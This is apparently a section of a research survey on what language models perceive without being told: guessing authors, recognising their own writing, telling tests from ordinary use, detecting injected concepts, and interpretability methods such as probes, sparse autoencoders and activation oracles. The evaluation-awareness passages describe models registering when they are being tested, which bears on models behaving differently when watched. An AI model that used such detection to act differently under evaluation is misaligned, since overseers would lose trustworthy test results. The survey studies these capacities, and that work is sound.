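The characters in a line determine its length, but a text is only evidence of who wrote it or whether it is part of a test, because those are facts about where it came from. The four conditions can still apply to these facts, since a model can estimate them from the text, act on the estimate and be wrong. A model's own internal states fit the definition less well because they aren't properties of the input.

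### Guessing the author

Next-token prediction rewards a model for estimating who is writing. If a stands for a possible author, the best prediction for the next word w is

P(w | text) = Σ P(a | text) · P(w | text, a), summed over authors a

A cardiologist and a teenager might both begin a sentence with "My heart" and continue it very differently. A model that predicts both continuations well behaves as if it had considered who was writing, even if it keeps no separate estimate of the author.

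In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) presented the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from the text in a prompt. They found that anonymising the text did little to prevent these inferences.

Some models can now identify the individual who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. One collection contained 15,136 peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, ranging from 13% in an anthropology forum to 79% in a C++ programming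 forum.

These answers rely heavily on stored knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it described as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as unknown to it. Unlike recalling the colour of lemons, though, naming a writer requires the model to match what it has learned about them to an unseen text, much as a person recognises a friend in a new photograph.

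It is hard to be sure that a model hasn't been told who the author is. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text which that person had written. They then sent nearly all their queries through an interface that doesn't pass on account details. The subject of a text can also narrow down the author, since only a few people may work on a review's topic. Having an AI system rewrite the texts protected the authors only partly, because clues in the content remained. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure only how well models recognize style.

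Style can also mislead models. In ordinary data, older people tend to write more formally, so a model could guess ages fairly well from formality. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged the writers' ages when the texts went against this stereotype. *DAIQ* (2025) asked models to infer people's gender, race and location from questions that contained no evidence of them, and the models guessed anyway.

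*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested whether an author's age could be predicted from the running summary that a Qwen model keeps of what it has read. A predictor given 0.174% of the numbers in this summary was off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age. The 300 authors came from SynthPAI, a dataset of invented people, so their comments may express age mainly through stereotypes. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses age for anything. The models studied by Desai's group did use their estimate, but only to answer a direct question, which doesn't show whether they also use it when nobody asks.

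### Recognising a model's own writing

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and those grades would be biased if models favoured their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that some models could pick out their own summaries. When they trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell roughly in proportion.

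*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes later work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a "self-recognition" direction in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By steering along it, they could make the model claim or deny having written a text, regardless of who wrote it. This doesn't show how reliably the direction tracks actual authorship.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) reported weaker results. Models did about as well as chance when asked which of ten models had written a text. On the simpler question of whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering no if one text in ten were its own.

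Desai's group got much better results with newer models, but only when identifying the company behind a text. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 97.5% to 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, compared with 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025. This makes sense if models learn each other's habits from text in circulation, because a model finishes most of its training before its own writing can circulate.

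These models thus seem to recognise a house style. In their explanations, they cite Claude's spaces around dashes and quiet story endings, and the missing comma before "and" in GPT models' lists. All three attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's output, which could have passed on the style. A Claude model that attributes its own story to Claude may only be recognising that style.

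### Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. On transcripts in which a model carried out tasks with tools, the best result was 0.95.

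*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models. Each model answered up to five questions, chosen because they worked best for that model, and the share of "test" answers was the score. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Writing style mattered here too. Six models judged real conversations that the same six models had taken part in, and every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, although it should have explained none. Most of this came from the model's style rather than its users' requests. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages.

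"Being a test" may not be a single property. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation (a score of at most 0.05), but it scored above 0.89 when asked about the conversation's origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain a real programming problem.

Asking may also suggest to the model that it may be in a test. If this raised every score equally, the AUC would stay the same, because it depends only on the ranking. But the effect might be larger for ambiguous transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what a model would detect unprompted.

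A probe avoids the question altogether. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues used linear probes to read the distinction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended this to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations gave them a direction:

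v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

They then measured how far the activations for other prompts pointed along v. At the best layer, this measure separated real chats from the questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The researchers used neither set of prompts to derive v, so the probe is less likely to have learned quirks of those prompts. But the two sets also differ in subject and style, and at several layers the probe did worse than chance.

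The models rarely put any of this into words. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Prompts that the probe flagged were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about being tested (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). Such remarks are common elsewhere; according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic reported that their rate in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting these remarks is evidently a poor way to measure how often a model registers a test.

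Of the four conditions, "unplanned" looks fairly secure, because Heidari and colleagues could read the distinction from two Olmo models before those models were trained as assistants. "Unstated" is more doubtful, since a page of multiple-choice questions is almost explicitly a test. The steering evidence for "used" is weak. Steering towards the evaluator side of the direction made several models talk more about being evaluated, but one would expect this of any direction built from sentences about evaluators. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite stronger evidence from studies in which steering or deleting similar directions changed how models behaved in safety tests.

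### Injecting a concept

When a model says that it is thinking about bread, it makes a claim about itself, not about its input. Such a claim can be fluent and completely made up, since the training text is full of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested these reports by planting a state whose content he knew:

1. He asked a Claude model to tell him about a word, such as "bread". He recorded the residual stream just before the reply and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector for bread.
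2. In a new conversation, he explained that researchers might inject thoughts into the model. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer.
4. A second model checked whether the reply made sense, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept.

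The order matters in the last step because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could work out from its own words that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 passed all the checks in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%, but a guessing model would almost never name the right word.

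An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it. The success rate with this prompt was 18%.

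Even so, the model usually failed. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept. The vivid details in successful replies, such as a thought that felt like a light coming on in a dark room, may be invented.

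*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with the open models Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which also detected some injections and raised no false alarms with the original prompt. Before it was trained as an assistant, however, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. That training was not designed to teach introspection, but it produced the ability whatever the pairs were about.

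The same study traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features make the model answer no by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. Detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely different parts of the model, with naming in later layers, so a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two other large open models often detected an injection but guessed the wrong concept, such as "apple".

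Two simpler explanations remain for a model's report that it detects an injection. The first is that the injection makes the model more inclined to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this effect in Llama-3.1-8B even when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey's control rules this out for Opus 4.1, but results from small models need the same check. The second is that the model notices something odd without registering that the oddity is in its own states. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes this possibility and cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input.

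Lindsey has some evidence against the second reading, because his models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words. But wrong guesses like "apple" would be expected if a model detected something unusual without having access to its content. That seems the better description, at least for the open models.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday use. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected the bread vector earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. This error shows that the model's answer followed the false internal record, much as a person in prism glasses reaches to the wrong side.

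### What a model can use but not say

People adjust their posture while reading without being able to describe how. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this example to introduce a similar divide in Claude. In the underlying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and others at Anthropic look for the representations that a model can put into words.

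Its main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token, either now or later. To find these directions, the researchers calculated how a small change to the stream h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer at the same position and later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

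J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output weights gives one direction per token. Because of the averaging, the directions represent what the model is generally ready to say, not what an activation happens to do in one context. (Other methods translate activations into whole sentences.)

The researchers then split the vectors for various concepts into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they replaced one part of the vector with the same part from a different sport's vector. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the small part, and in 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder. Most of what the model represents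 about a concept is therefore not in a form it can readily report.

They also returned to line wrapping. They gave the model wrapped passages with different tasks, and then swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. For one passage, the results were as follows:

| Task | Numbers visible through the lens | Response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
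| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Say how long the line is | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The pattern held across 11 passages. The model must have some estimate of length to wrap the text, but it seems to put that estimate into words only when a question requires it. The unchanged line break is less informative than it looks, because swapping number directions has little effect if no number is active along them. The lens also works poorly in the first third of the model, where Haiku builds its character count.

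A similar experiment with languages avoids the first problem. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was visible through the lens whatever the task. When the model was asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. So a model may not be using a representation for its current task, even if the representation is active and the model could report it.

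### Why asking is weak evidence

These results explain why a model can overstate or understate its own abilities. If a user asks how long a line is, the question changes how the model represents the length. A model that answers incorrectly may still be able to wrap text, and even a correct answer doesn't show how it does so.

A model's denial may also reflect how it was trained to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that deleting the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The unmodified model could apparently detect many of the injected concepts that it denied detecting.

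A model's explanation of a correct answer can be just as unreliable. When Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 whether people or AI systems had written various texts, it sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before such systems existed. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice, so the dates had almost no effect on its answers.

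Self-reports can still be useful when researchers check them against performance. Opus 5.5's ratings of how well it knew authors predicted which ones it could identify, even though it saw only their names when rating them. The model may have based its ratings on each author's fame, without inspecting its own memory.

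## How to find a capacity nobody was looking for

To train a probe, a researcher must choose a quantity, such as the number of characters since the last line break, and label thousands of tokens with its value. This is impossible for a capacity nobody has thought of, and even knowing what a model can do may not be enough. Gurnee and colleagues knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps text. They began with probes and patching alone, partly to test whether they needed a sparse dictionary, but made little progress.

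In hindsight, they could see why. They hadn't realised that the model keeps the character count separate from the line width, so they designed some of their probes to find a mixture of the width and the token's position. They also didn't expect the width to be present only at line-break tokens. And they looked for each quantity along a straight line, but the model represents them on curves. Probes work much better for someone who already knows these things. Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech used probes to find the count in open models, but they had the Haiku study to guide them.

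Unsupervised methods helped Gurnee's group. These methods sort a model's activity into groups or break it down into features, without anyone choosing in advance which quantity to look for. Someone still has to work out what the groups or features represent, and this turned out to be a large part of the work.

### Grouping predictions by the weights they depend on

Michaud and colleagues looked for skills by starting from a model's predictions. For any prediction, one can calculate how a small change to each of the model's weights would make it better or worse. This list of numbers is called the gradient. If two predictions depend on the same part of the model, changes to the same weights should affect both, so their gradients should be similar. Michaud and colleagues applied this idea to the 70-million-parameter Pythia model:

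1. They collected 10,000 tokens from the Pile that the model had predicted correctly with a probability of at least 90%. They left out tokens that it could have copied from a phrase earlier in the text.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient for the weights in the attention heads and MLPs and scaled it to length 1.
3. They measured the angle between the gradients for every pair of tokens.
4. A clustering algorithm used these angles to sort the tokens into 400 groups.
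5. They read through the groups to see what the predictions in each had in common.

In most groups, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. In one more abstract group, it was continuing a numbered sequence, where the next token differs from case to case. In another, it was predicting line breaks in fixed-width text. Nobody had to suggest line wrapping beforehand, so the method can find a capacity that researchers hadn't considered.

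Gurnee and colleagues describe the line breaks as one of the top 400 groups, but 400 was the number of groups that Michaud's team had requested. The result shows that these line breaks had similar gradients, not that wrapping text is among the model's 400 most important skills. It also identifies only a behaviour, and a researcher would still have to work out that it requires a character count and a line width.

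The method assumes that each prediction depends on just one skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic. They tested the method on a small network they had trained on 500 known tasks. Gradients were more similar within a task than between tasks, but the group sizes did not match how common the tasks were.

The 90% threshold would also have excluded Haiku's line break in the aluminum prompt, at 0.79. A capacity that only shifts uncertain predictions, such as estimating an author's age, might not show up in any group. The size of the gradients is another obstacle. Each one here contained almost 19 million numbers, and a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 3,000 times as many. Michaud and colleagues say the method is neither very principled nor scalable.

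### Learning features without labels

A sparse dictionary breaks down the activations themselves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the standard form of one kind, the sparse autoencoder. If x is the residual stream at one token, then

z = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = zD

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · R(z)

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix W to get one number for each feature, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The resulting numbers, z, are the features' activities. The second line is the decoder. Each row of D is one feature's direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activity and adds the results to make a copy of x.

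Training adjusts W and D to lower the loss, which has two parts. The first is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty. R(z) is larger when more features are active or when they are more strongly active, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Every row of D must have length 1, since training could otherwise avoid some of the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

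Without the penalty, the features would probably mean very little. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,768 or 65,536 features on Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has only 4,096 numbers per token. With so many directions to combine, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild any x exactly. Allowing only 64 to 256 active features favours directions that recur in the data. If the activations vary with the position in a line, a few features for line position are an efficient way to represent this, even though nobody gave the procedure any information about characters.

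A dictionary's training loss rewards accurate copying of the activations, whether or not the copied information affects the model's behaviour. Information that makes up only a tiny part of the activations may therefore never get its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance, but the unexplained part could still contain something small and important.

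### Tracing one prediction

Gurnee and colleagues had a dictionary of 10 million features, far too many to read through, so they used an attribution graph to find the ones that mattered for a single prediction. They built the graph backwards from the output, in this case the line break after "also called". Each node is a feature active at a particular token, and each link shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the output.

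In the first graph for the aluminum prompt, several links ran from the previous line break to features that predict a new one, which suggested that the model was using information it had stored there. But a basic attribution graph takes each head's attention as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. The researchers therefore broke down the match between the head's query and key into pairs of features, which led them to the boundary heads. They also noticed that several counting features were often active together at different strengths, and suspected that these features were pieces of a curve.

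A graph covers only one prompt, and anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct appears in it as an unexplained remainder. The links also don't show what the features represent. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks or wrapped text.

### From a vague "newline" feature to a variable

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading passages in which it is highly active. For these features, those passages all looked alike. The differences became clear only when the researchers measured the features on rewrapped prose, a synthetic text in which they knew the exact character count at every token.

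For each feature f and each count c, they calculated

m_f(c) = average activity of f over all tokens with character count c

and looked for features whose average changed a lot as c went from 1 to 150. A feature for the names of metals should have about the same average at every count, because metals can appear anywhere in a line. A feature that responds at 35 to 55 characters will have a high average there and a low one elsewhere. This is how they found the ten count features. It matters that the averages also rose and fell smoothly, because a few of 10 million features could vary widely by chance, but chance variation would jump about from one count to the next.

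Sinii and Balagansky similarly ranked the features in public dictionaries by the variance of each feature's average activity across positions. This method can find position-tracking features that a search for correlation with position would miss, such as one that peaks halfway along the line and is equally weak at both ends. In each of the three models they examined this way, the peaks of the top 20 features were spread over almost the whole line.

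One still has to average by the right variable. Suppose a feature is active at line breaks in wrapped text. It might respond to the document's line width, the length of the line that has just ended, or the number of characters by which that line fell short of the width. Some made-up lines can separate these possibilities:

| Line | Line width | Length | Characters short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 47 | 3 |
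| B | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 12 |

A feature for line width would respond equally to A and B. A feature for the shortfall would respond equally to B and C, and a feature for length would respond differently to each of the three.

Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that represent the shortfall and help Haiku predict the first word of the next line. After line B, for example, that word must have at least 12 letters, because "temperature" would have fit on the line and "temperatures" would not. The researchers warn that someone skimming examples might dismiss these as ordinary newline features.

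Using several line widths was essential. If every line were 50 characters wide, the characters written and the characters remaining would always add up to 50, so a feature that tracked one would seem to track the other equally well. Sinii and Balagansky used only 150-character lines, which leaves some of their features ambiguous. A feature that peaks after 140 characters might respond to the 140 already written or to the 10 that remain.

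Synthetic text can also omit cases that occur in real documents. Rewrapped prose has no paragraph breaks, so a line ends early only when the next word is too long to fit. In a real document, a line may also end early because the paragraph is over, and then the next word can be any length. One would have to check separately what the shortfall features do in that case.

Researchers can also make new discoveries by studying a known mechanism, without having to guess a new variable. Gurnee's group found the "@@" effect by looking at what else the counting heads did, and Dunefsky's group similarly found possible countdowns in tables and hashes. This method only finds phenomena related to something already understood, but it takes little work and gives specific leads.

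### Why automatic labels miss position

Many public dictionaries come with automatic labels. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers could search these labels for unexpected capacities, but only if the labels are reliable. Sinii and Balagansky compared the labels for their position features with the features' measured activity and found that the labels sounded plausible but often missed what the features did. They don't say how many labels were wrong.

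The likely reason is that the passages have nothing visible in common. They share the number of characters before the active token, but the labelling model also receives the passages as tokens. It would have to count the characters in each passage and notice that the counts were similar, which is much harder than describing the words or punctuation. If an excerpt started partway through a line, the labelling model could not recover the count at all.

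It might help to give the labelling model each feature's average activity by character count, table column, bracket depth and so on, as well as examples. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that automatic labels improved by AI agents would have sped up their work. But someone would still have to include the right variable in the list of variables.

### One curve in many pieces

Even a correct label describes only one feature, which may be a small part of a larger structure. Bhalla and colleagues measured how many features it took to rebuild curves already known to exist in Llama-3.1-8B, such as those for days, years, colours and temperatures. Ideally, a curve that lies in three dimensions would need about three features, but the reconstruction kept improving well beyond that number because the dictionaries had spread each curve over many partly redundant features.

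Some features for calendar years, for example, responded to a particular decade, while others responded to a particular last digit. A label such as "years ending in 7" might be accurate for one of these features, but it wouldn't show that the model arranges years along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues warn that looking at such features in isolation can even suggest a meaning that isn't there.

They therefore tried to find out which features belong together, without using labels. They recorded only whether each feature was active (s = 1) or not (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

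p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active. After allowing for all the other features, Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling Jᵢⱼ of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same curve. Features for Monday and Thursday, for instance, would rarely be active at the same token, but both represent days of the week.

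Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, and the couplings matched the correct grouping. In Llama, the couplings also clearly separated features for colours, days and temperatures, although the test used only three features for each. The more obvious method of comparing the features' directions did not separate them. When the researchers applied the procedure to a whole dictionary, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they hadn't been looking for, which seemed to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

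This is encouraging because nobody had to name the quantity before the search. Someone still had to recognise it afterwards, and such an interpretation is hard to check. A researcher can test whether a group of features tracks line length by counting characters, but there is no similar way to measure how imprecise a passage sounds. The same procedure ought to group Haiku's ten count features, since neighbouring ones overlap and distant ones exclude each other, but a person would still have to guess that the group tracks the number of characters.

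Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping a workaround, since many features respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the couplings. They argue for dictionaries that treat whole curves as their basic units. So far, this has only partly solved the problem. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested dictionaries built from small blocks of directions. These split curves less often than sparse autoencoders do, and nearly always into exactly two pieces. Each piece covers examples that the other misses, so training does not favor removing either one.

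### Asking another model about the activations

If interpreting features is the bottleneck, it would be useful to have a model that could read activations and describe them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this. An activation oracle receives a question together with some placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add a vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

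h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so vectors from different layers need no further adjustment. The oracle learned from about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified a text (for example, by sentiment), or predicted the tokens just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help the user guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another kind of secret, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models altered like this, so it had learned something fairly general.

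These experiments test retrieval more than discovery, because the researchers knew there was a secret word and asked for it. One experiment came closer to discovery. The researchers gave the oracle the difference between the activations of an altered model and the original, and asked it only in general terms to describe what was happening. An AI agent using the oracle's answers could usually tell what subject the altered model had been trained on, such as risky financial advice, but it did no better than an agent using an existing method. When a model picks up a capacity in ordinary training, there may be no suitable original to compare the model with.

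Oracles' answers can also be unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracle often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate when an answer is uncertain. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed. "Text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text, could explain many apparent successes.

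Text inversion is a particular problem for finding implicit perception. Suppose an oracle correctly reports that a line is nearly full. It might have read the model's own estimate of the line's length, or it might have recovered the words on the line and estimated their length itself. In the second case, its answer would not show whether the original model was tracking the length.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained oracles on questions that would be hard to answer from the preceding text alone, and supplied activations from several layers. The average score on their set of tests, adjusted so that guessing would score 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that the oracles still frequently make things up. They also found that some earlier results had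 been too pessimistic. On one yes-or-no task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it usually answered no. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when yes was correct, with an AUC of 0.83.

Asking repeatedly can filter out many bad guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, they got an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. For discovery, a few reliable leads are more useful than many doubtful ones. However, agreement doesn't protect against text inversion, because an oracle could reconstruct the same text every time.

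### Automating the search

Much of the work on line breaks was routine, and AI agents could in principle write the synthetic text, average the features and draw the graphs. It is an open question whether they could also think of the right variable.

Some systems leave little room for unexpected findings. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent coordinates two others. The first finds dictionary features that mark each category in a set of texts, and the second explains those features. The coordinating agent's instructions forbid it to invent new tasks. The pipeline could save a lot of time, but it will mainly find differences between the categories it is given. If no category concerns line length, nothing directs it to look for a character count.

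*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied a more independent agent, which designs its own experiments and revises its explanations based on the results. When the researchers judged the agent by whether it could reproduce earlier analyses, it seemed competitive with those analyses, but they found serious problems with this way of judging agents. Such a test is a poor measure of discovery because people have already found every capacity in it, and the agent may have read about them during training. A fairer test would be to train a model to have an unusual capacity, keep any description of that capacity out of published text, and see whether an agent could find it.

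An agent's main advantage may be that it can try many more variables than a person would. But testing 500 variables against 10 million features means 5 billion comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. The agent would need to replicate its best findings on new text before anyone relied on them.

Researchers can also search for capacities by studying only a model's behaviour. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model act as a scientist and invent tasks for another model, or for itself, and then scored the attempts automatically. The method found thousands of apparent capabilities and failures in GPT, Claude and Llama models, and the automatic scores agreed well with human judgments in surveys.

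Having a model invent the tasks is a good way to find abilities that developers never tested. But the search is limited to tasks that model can come up with, and thousands of tasks may involve far fewer distinct abilities. Success on a task also doesn't show which properties of the input the tested model used. Searches based mostly on direct questions could miss implicit perception entirely, since a model may be unable to report what it has estimated. To find such capacities, the tasks would have to include ordinary text for the model to continue, in versions that vary a property the text doesn't state.

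## How to test whether a suspected capacity is real and in use

A search for unexpected capacities produces leads, such as a feature that seems to respond to line length or a surprising success on an invented task. Researchers can test these leads with four kinds of evidence, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Explanation it removes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds on new inputs | It memorised the answers | It relies on another cue, such as the number of tokens |
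| A probe can decode the quantity while that cue stays constant | The model has only the other cue | The quantity is a by-product that no later step uses |
| Changing the quantity changes the behaviour it should affect and little else | The quantity is a by-product | The change worked by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| The account correctly predicts new failures | The account merely fits results already known | Another mechanism makes the same mistakes |

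Failures are the strongest evidence because rival accounts often predict the same successes. A model that counts tokens and a model that counts characters will both break many lines correctly, but they will go wrong on different lines. The "@@" illusion is good evidence of this kind because the researchers chose the symbol by looking at what the counting heads did elsewhere. Such a test also needs inputs that the account predicts will be harmless, because otherwise any disruption would seem to confirm the account.

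Each of the last three steps depends on tools that can mislead.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe can learn to label words correctly from almost any vectors that keep the words distinguishable, whether or not the vectors represent the property in question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 options, using vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Grammar is no help with random labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

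selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it could do nearly as well with meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy only to 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random parts of it during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

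Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that a probe can use this to look up the word's usual part of speech.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a low selectivity score means that we can't tell whether the probe used the property or something else. It doesn't prove that the property is absent. The control can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, though other tests had suggested the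 opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels comes entirely from the probe. If a model's vectors identify each word very clearly, random labels are easy to look up, and the success is partly due to the vectors.

A control for a character-count probe should test whether the probe relies on the number of tokens since the last line break, which it could multiply by an average length. This is the most likely shortcut, and random labels for each word would not test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled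 the labels only among states from the same position. A probe trained on these labels can learn from position but from nothing else. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

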